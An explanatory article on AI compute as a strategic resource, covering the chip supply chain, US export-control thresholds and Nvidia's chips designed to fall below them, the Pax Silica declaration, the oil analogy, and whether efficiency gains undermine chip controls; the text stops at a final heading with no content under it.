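# Compute as a Strategic Resource: Export Controls, Stockpiling and the Concentration of AI Capability

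## What AI compute is and how it is made

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the production of those chips, and demand has exceeded what they can make. Governments and companies therefore treat compute as a strategic resource, roughly as states once treated oil. The United States restricts who may buy the best chips, and AI developers compete to secure future supply. People disagree about whether such policies work, and about whether owning compute gives a company or a state any real control over the direction of AI.

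### Chips and the units that measure them

Most of the computation in a modern AI model is multiplication of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Each entry in the result takes a short series of multiplications and additions, and all the entries can be calculated at the same time. An ordinary processor has a modest number of fast, versatile cores and suits long sequences of varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but they are also very well suited to matrix arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, then adapted them to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, which could each multiply two four-by-four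 matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. Google designs a rival kind of AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the Tensor Core's result takes four multiplications and four additions, so the core performs 16 × 8 = 128 FLOP per tick. Suppose a developer trains a large model by running 10,000 chips at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second. The total is 10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A single chip would need about 2,700 years to do the same job. In practice, the 10,000 chips would need more than 100 days, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

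Developers link thousands of chips together mainly because of that arithmetic, but also because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory. Chips that share a model must keep exchanging intermediate results, and distance slows the exchange. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers therefore usually put the whole cluster in one large data centre.

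FLOP are a good measure of a training run, but analysts describe a collection of different chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format that chips can process quickly) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s and 50,000 TPUv7s holds about 215,000 H100-equivalents.

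The H100-equivalent is based on speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Memory is one possible reason. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. On a task that moves a lot of data, a chip with a high H100-equivalent rating may sit idle much of the time, waiting for data. US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance, which also accounts for the bit length of the numbers.

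Developers use the same chips for training and inference. In training, the model makes predictions about a huge body of text or images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to reduce the errors. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for research. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight for every word fragment in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every fragment the model reads or writes. A single answer therefore uses far less compute than a training run. But a developer trains a model once and may then run many copies of it for months, so a popular model can use more compute in inference than in training.

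### From chip design to cloud rental

The supply chain begins with design, and Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped chips equivalent to 2.96 million H100s, which Voronoi's *Ranked* puts at 65.5% of the total for five large designers. Google had about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had 3% to 5% each. Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, credits the Nvidia count to Epoch AI, whose estimates could mostly be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's position also depends on CUDA, its software framework for programming GPUs. AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in hardware performance, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, but not by enough to shift the market much. In August, Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia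 took in $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter.

Fabrication turns the design into circuits on a silicon wafer. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes firms making chips to their own designs. Both percentages cover all chips, including those for phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, because Nvidia and AMD depend on the most advanced production lines, where TSMC is strongest. Capacity on those lines is short, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

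TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Lasers produce this light by vaporising drops of tin 50,000 times a second, Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters in January 2026. Analysts they cite put ASML's share of the market for all types of lithography systems at about 90%. The EUV machines cost about $250 million each, according to Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026), and would-be rivals in China and the United States are working on alternatives. China announced progress in October, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judged that the country was still far behind ASML.

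An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data over a very wide connection. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean export statistics, so they are less reliable than company accounts.

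Assembly has two stages. The first, advanced packaging, joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC is also a leading supplier of advanced packaging, and Zeng puts the company's capacity target for its CoWoS packaging process at 125,000 wafers a month. In the second stage, electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packaged chips into servers.

The servers go to data centres, most of which belong to a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but installation takes time, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips enter operation one quarter after their sale.

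A data centre also needs electricity before it can open. An earlier count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covered about 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips alone could draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Cooling, networking and other overheads roughly double a facility's draw, which would bring the total to about 20 gigawatts. Local utilities supply most of this power, and some operators generate their own.

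Many users of compute rent time on chips from a cloud company over a network instead of buying their own. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research's figures for spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Alibaba and Oracle 4% each. This market, worth $168 billion a quarter, includes ordinary business computing as well as AI. CoreWeave, which had 2%, belongs to a newer group of companies that mainly rent out AI chips. heise online's *Cloud Market* lists Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda among the others in this group, which the industry calls neoclouds.

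### Chokepoints and export controls

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. EUV lithography is the clearest case, with one supplier and no substitute on sale. Advanced fabrication and the packaging that TSMC does alongside it come close. Sastry and colleagues name design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a few firms dominate.

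Whether memory and design are chokepoints depends on who is cutting off supply. SK hynix could not cut off the supply of HBM by itself. Its share fell from 64% to 50% in a year while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, so customers evidently can switch. But a buyer that all three producers refused would be in serious trouble, and two of the three are South Korean. Nvidia faces competitors in design, but the largest of them are American. In late 2025, US companies designed about 97% of the compute shipped by the five firms in Epoch AI's count. The true share is somewhat lower, because Huawei is the only Chinese designer counted. Design is therefore a strong chokepoint for the US government, though a weak one for Nvidia alone. Server assembly, power and cloud rental have too many suppliers to be chokepoints of this kind, but a shortage of any of them can still delay a project.

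Governments use chokepoints mainly through export controls. An export control requires exporters to get a government licence, which may carry conditions, before they send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can apply to a chip made in Taiwan. Other governments have their own controls. ASML, for example, needs a Dutch licence to ship its more advanced machines to China.

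### Why developers want more compute

Developers go to this expense because larger training runs have generally produced better models, and have done so predictably. A 2024 review by Sastry and colleagues describes general performance as improving steadily as developers apply more compute. Researchers usually express the relation as a power law in which the model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Returns diminish steeply but do not stop, so a developer that wants to stay ahead has to multiply its compute rather than add fixed amounts.

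Better chips cover only part of the increase. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. At that pace, demand grows three- to sevenfold in the 17 months it takes Nvidia's chips to double in speed. Developers therefore need about 1.6 to 3.6 times as many chip-hours every 17 months, which they get by using more chips or longer runs.

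Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, which matters for any policy that uses it as one. A lower prediction error does not show which particular skills a model will gain. Capability also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips, and Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier work had. They also note that specialised systems have achieved impressive results in some fields with far less compute than the leading general models need. Since 2024, developers have also used extra compute after training, improving results on hard problems by letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

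## Deciding whether compute can be controlled as oil was

A government that wants to use compute as states once used oil must be able to withhold it. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that governments can do so, at least to a degree. It claims that compute, like oil, is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce.

### The case for the comparison

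The claim about value rests largely on what developers pay. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to a press report that IAPS cites, and the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled almost every year since 2019. IAPS supports the claim about concentration with estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, and with the narrowness of the supply chain. It puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80–95%. That looks high compared with the 65.5% figure for late 2025, which comes from a count that includes Google's chips, but TSMC and ASML remain as dominant as the essay describes.

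The evidence for scarcity is mixed. IAPS notes that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. But if speed doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit numbers, the newer chip is about eleven times as fast, and each operation costs roughly three quarters less. Compute is scarce in the sense that buyers want more of it than factories can make, even though the world has far more of it than before.

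IAPS compares a chip embargo to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan produced little oil of its own, and the shortage weakened it as the Second World War went on. The production of advanced AI chips is more concentrated today than oil production was then, so IAPS expects a chip embargo to be at least as feasible. As further evidence, it cites American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it describes as meaningful but imperfect. The 1941 embargo is good evidence that one state can cut off another's supply, but it gives little reason to expect the other state to comply, since Japan responded by going to war and seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

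Sastry and colleagues ask a more precise question, namely what makes any input to AI governable, and they name four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can find large quantities of it, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if a regulator can measure it. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute, the other inputs to AI and the finished model on each:

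| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements based on fairly concrete facts. A large data centre needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and cooling, and usually a permit, and it is visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres large enough to train frontier models existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed and memory.

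Published algorithms are harder to control than hardware because anyone who downloads a paper can easily copy them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may control it.

Compute's high scores come with caveats. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, although nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A government that finds a data centre still learns little about what runs inside unless the owner monitors its customers and reports on them, which raises privacy problems. The supply chain is concentrated today, but no physical law requires this, so it could spread out.

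### Pax Silica

The United States and its partners made the comparison part of their diplomacy on 11 December 2025, when they signed the Pax Silica Declaration at a summit in Washington. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the declaration's prologue, which states that the 20th century ran on oil and steel, and "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The main text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* opens more blandly, with the signatories recognising a reliable supply chain as indispensable to their mutual economic security and expecting AI to drive demand for energy and critical minerals.

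ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, lists seven first signatories of Pax Silica: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. ITIF's list of the first seven omits the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the Netherlands as a founding member and Taiwan as a guest. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

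People disagree about what Pax Silica is for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers saw a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, whereas the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. Much of its stated purpose is defensive. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, complained at the Hudson Institute that opponents were using dependency "as a leash", and ITIF says the group's aims include reducing dependence on vulnerable suppliers and increasing production in trusted countries. A country can treat compute like oil because it hopes to cut others off or because it fears being cut off, and that fear seems to have motivated Pax Silica at least as much as the hope.

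That distinction also bears on whether oil is the right model. AI policy more often borrows from nuclear development, and Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer the comparison with oil because private companies develop chips and AI, and a huge range of public and private users depend on them. They therefore find the history of how governments have shaped the oil trade more instructive than the history of the bomb. They recommend rules to keep the chip market stable, international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials, norms for the ethical use of AI, and policies on the environmental harm from chips and AI.

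Under the nuclear model, governments restrict nuclear materials to keep the number of holders small, because a single misuse could be catastrophic, whereas oil policy is meant to get supplies to most buyers most of the time. American chip policy is meant to do both, and the two aims conflict whenever a large but not entirely trusted customer wants to buy.

### Where chips differ from oil

A country that lacks chip factories can try to build them, which it cannot do with oil deposits. Control over chips therefore lasts only until rivals catch up. Sastry and colleagues note that EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so catching up may take a long time. IAPS also compares compute with steel production capacity, which is a better match than oil in this respect because countries can build it.

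Unlike oil, chips are also not consumed by use. An oil embargo weakens an army as soon as its reserves run down, but a country that can no longer import chips can keep running the ones it has. It falls behind gradually, as rivals install faster chips and its own age and fail. A chip embargo therefore works slowly and is better suited to a contest over several years than to a crisis.

Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay on national compute strategies, that nobody can stockpile the text and decisions that a running model produces. A country that buys AI services from abroad therefore has no reserve if the supplier stops. This risk arises because a chip, unlike oil, can serve a user on another continent. Controlling chips at the border does not by itself stop anyone from renting them in a foreign data centre. But the owner of that data centre can end the service in seconds,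 whereas an oil exporter cannot take back a barrel already delivered.

CSIS observes that compute has no single geographic point of capture and depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. It concludes that this makes a traditional embargo harder but leaves room for more limited and conditional pressure. IAPS is also right that chip production is more concentrated than oil production. The two claims are compatible because a single stage, such as EUV lithography, may have only one supplier, while the stages are spread across different countries. Any one of several governments can therefore cause a shortage, but to direct where the world's compute goes for years, a government needs the others to cooperate or has to compel them.

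People can copy what compute produces, and this is probably the difference from oil that matters most for policy. Oil yields heat and motion that are gone once used, whereas a training run yields a file of weights that a developer can publish or a spy can steal. A country that could never have assembled the chips to train a model may therefore still obtain it. The country would need compute to run the model, but far less than the developer needed to train it.

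### What hosting data centres gives a country

Oil made the Gulf states powerful, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hope to repeat this with compute. They have cheap energy, capital and governments that can approve construction quickly. American companies face permitting delays and crowded grids at home, where data centres used 4.4% of electricity in 2023 and may use three times that share by 2028. CSIS expects an "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on Gulf sites to expand quickly and the Gulf relies on American chips. The Gulf states can also buy from China, which sells less advanced chips with fewer conditions. The arrangement would tie the United States to a region it had hoped to be less involved in, where data centres are now exposed to attack, as oil facilities have been.

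Saudi Arabia owns its oil fields, but a country that hosts data centres has to keep importing chips, which weakens this version of the comparison. Leicht doubts that hosting alone gives a country much power. A country might sensibly want enough compute for a few sensitive uses, for all its domestic inference, for training specialised models, or for training at the frontier. Each goal requires different chips, security and amounts of compute, and Leicht thinks most governments planning to build have not chosen one.

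An "AI oil power" would have to go beyond all of these and export compute. It could then earn rent, restrict world supply, sell capacity to countries that started late, or, in an extreme crisis, let its supplier's rival use its imported chips. Leicht counts a country as a major oil power in the 2010s if it produced about 5% of the world's oil. The UAE's 2025 deal with the United States might give it about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 if everything went to plan, which Leicht thought could be 5–10% of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and would sell another 18 million in 2026 at the pace of the last quarter of 2025. The UAE would then hold about 5% of the total, or less if sales grew. Most other national projects that Leicht looked at aimed for 100,000 to 500,000, or about 1% at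 best.

Even the UAE's leverage would have limits. If it pressured its customers or broke its agreements, its supplier could withhold the next generation of chips, and the installed ones would fall behind within a few years. Leicht thinks the UAE's more lasting advantage is its ability to power and run chips quickly when other countries cannot. That ability is valuable, but it is more like owning a good refinery than owning the oil, because the UAE would still depend on its supplier for chips.

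### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

Critics of chip controls have a more basic objection, which would apply even if a government could track every chip. Governments restrict compute to limit capability, but the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives some examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price. Costs fell partly because hardware got cheaper and partly because algorithms improved. Chip controls can block the hardware, but algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them.

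The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in late 2024 while under American chip controls. It matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, from early 2023, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS attributes the saving to more efficient algorithms and better Nvidia chips. Soon after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Writing for the Brookings Institution, in a passage that IAPS quotes, John Villasenor argued that the controls were partly responsible for this kind of progress because "scarcity fosters innovation". He argued that Chinese companies short of chips were learning to train models with less compute, and that once China could make its own advanced chips, which he considered inevitable, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods.

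IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips, companies would sell theirs off, and universities, which have little compute, would produce a growing share of new algorithms, but the opposite is happening. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks compute is unimportant, but Villasenor made the narrower claim that a shortage can push a company to find methods it would otherwise have missed. That can be true even if the company would much prefer to have the chips. The argument over DeepSeek therefore depends on who benefits from the methods once they are found.

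Pilz and colleagues use a simple model of how spending on training compute affects performance. If a developer spends i, hardware determines how many operations it gets, f_h(i), and algorithms determine the resulting performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. A small developer benefits when last year's best performance comes within its budget. But a large developer has the same improvements and more compute, so it also advances and reaches each new capability first.

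Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and a follower has one, neither adds hardware, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Today's frontier model takes ten units to train. After t years it takes 10/3^t, so the follower can train it with one unit when t = ln 10 / ln 3, or after about 2.1 years. By then the leader's ten units can do what would take a hundred today. Under the power law from the previous section, with b at 0.05, the leader's prediction error is still 11% lower than the follower's, as it was at the start. If the leader doubles its hardware every year while the follower adds none, the leader has about 43 times the follower's compute after those 2.1 years, and the follower is about 3.4 years behind.

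The delay is sensitive to the assumed threefold rate. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months apart, so a tenfold saving between them implies that costs fell about 3.7-fold a year, partly because of better chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much slower rate in a controlled experiment. They trained small models with every combination of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the delay for a follower with a tenth of the compute is 3.6 years. However, the models were tiny, using at most 10^19 FLOP, and the tests were easy.

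Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Patel and Han suspect that better model designs helped mainly by making very large amounts of compute usable at all. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by only 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by four times at 10^25. New methods of this kind widen the leader's advantage. Better data may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han think that careful selection of training text helps small models more, because large models have room to absorb a lot of low-quality text.

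The model of Pilz and colleagues understates the leader's advantage in other respects. It assumes that everyone learns of each improvement at once, but OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 and almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The model also holds budgets constant, while the largest developers have increased theirs much faster than anyone else. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run, so falling prices have not removed the need to spend.

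The follower catches up where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives anyone a useful lead at that task. In contests such as trading and litigation, by contrast, a slight edge over the opponent can be very valuable. The same is probably true of military uses.

The force of the efficiency objection therefore depends on what the control is meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, from a particular country for good, the objection succeeds, because chip controls can only delay access. Pilz and colleagues would use the delay to prepare defences, though they warn that in fields like biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage. If the aim is to stay ahead, falling compute requirements do not defeat it, because the leader benefits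 from them too.

### What faster-falling loss adds

All this assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, but new evidence from OpenAI suggests that progress at the frontier can change pace abruptly. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measures each model's error in predicting text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it further by rewarding good results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 of these models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year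 after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Under a power law, steady growth in compute should reduce error by less and less. A sudden steepening means that OpenAI increased its compute much faster than before, found better methods or data, or did both. If private methods caused most of the steepening, the leader's lead is growing faster than in the example above, and followers will have to rediscover those methods or wait for them to leak.

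The steep stretch of the curve may be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once in March 2026 with a model that drew on two years of research. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which he doubts but does not rule out because the test set is small.

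Pretraining loss also isn't the same as capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models too, but stressed that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer output.

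The case for chip controls depends on how much of the drop in loss came from extra chips and how much from better methods, which a loss curve cannot show. If it was mostly chips, the case for withholding them is stronger than it was a year ago. If it was mostly methods, the case depends heavily on how long OpenAI can keep those methods to itself.

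## Defining which chips are controlled

The phrase "advanced AI chip" is too vague for an exporter to tell whether a particular product needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore defines controlled chips by numbers that anyone can calculate from a chip's specification sheet and size.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The main number is total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

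TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the factor of 2 counts it as two operations. Specification sheets usually count it as two already, so their speed figure is multiplied only by the bit length.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises double speeds for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but these speeds don't count under the rules. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The B300, a current Nvidia chip, performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 56,000. Its TPP would be only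 about 36,000 based on its 8-bit speed.

The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. These are approximate values for the chips that matter most in the history of the rules, based on Nvidia's specifications and published chip sizes:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density |
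|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100, H800 and H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 239 at 8 bits | 1,912 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 193 at 8 bits | 1,544 | 5.2 |
| B300 (2025) | 14,000 at 4 bits | 56,000 | over 30 |

### Thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The first rules, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 (the name TPP came a year later) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 just met both conditions. Missing either one was enough to avoid the controls, so Nvidia left the processors almost unchanged, slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800.

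Slow links between chips hamper a large training run, but software can make up for some of the loss. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how it reorganised its training to cope with their limited bandwidth.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled. It also added a performance density test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes as "designed to preempt future workarounds". If a company split the H100's design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together. But each chip would still have a performance density of 19.4, so it would be controlled under the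 new test.

The revised entry has two tiers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, paragraph a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and paragraph b covers less powerful ones that could still train large AI systems.

- Paragraph a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- Paragraph b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

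For certain chips just below the main threshold, an exporter could notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

With the A800 and H800 now banned, Nvidia designed three more chips, each a few per cent below a different threshold. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400. The L20's TPP is above 1,600, but its performance density is 2% below 3.2. The L2 meets paragraph b's density threshold, but its TPP is 3.5% below 1,600.

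The density test made it expensive to build chips that fall outside the controls. A chip with a TPP of almost 2,400 needs about 750 mm² of silicon to keep its density under 3.2, and current lithography machines cannot print a single chip much larger than 850 mm². The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has 15% of its TPP.

The H20 also showed that the two numbers leave out memory bandwidth. It moves data to and from its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. Memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck when a model generates text for users, so an H20 can do well at inference despite its low TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth. The letter restored interconnect speed as a test 18 months after the bureau had dropped it from its rules.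 The government reversed its decision on the H20 that summer.

Because a contract chipmaker may not know what a customer's design can do or who will use it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also added a note to paragraph a in January 2025. The note requires chipmakers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Under the original version, one way to do so was to establish that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

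The other big rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned which countries could buy chips. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it through a new rule in November 2026. By then it had agreed to license sales of the H200 to China, under a January 2026 policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The November rule also uses TPP to measure whole data centres, and caps the compute they can provide to Chinese companies without a licence at 12,000,000.

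### How much performance the thresholds withhold

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how these changes affected a country under the controls. They checked 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs against the 2022 and 2025 rules, using each GPU's peak performance, chip area and interconnect bandwidth. They then divided the TPP of the best chip, the B300, by that of the best chip Nvidia could still export.

The gap in total processing performance (TPP) was 3.54-fold under the 2022 rules and 23.6-fold under the 2025 rules, when the H20 was the best exportable chip. It returned to 3.54-fold once the United States agreed to H200 sales, because the H200 and the H800, which was exportable under the 2022 rules, both have the H100's computing speed. In TPP, the H200 decision reversed the full effect of the 2023 redesign of the rules.

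At release prices, the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A buyer with enough money, electricity and space could therefore make up part of the performance gap by buying more of the weaker chips.

The gaps are also theoretical maximums in that the calculation assumes that the controls work, that nobody else sells comparable chips, and that chips run at their peak speeds. Much of the B300's advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits some tasks better than others. If every chip were compared using 8-bit numbers, the gaps would be about 15-fold for the H20 and 2.3-fold for the H200. TPP also ignores memory, which is the H20's strength.

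### Choosing where to put the line

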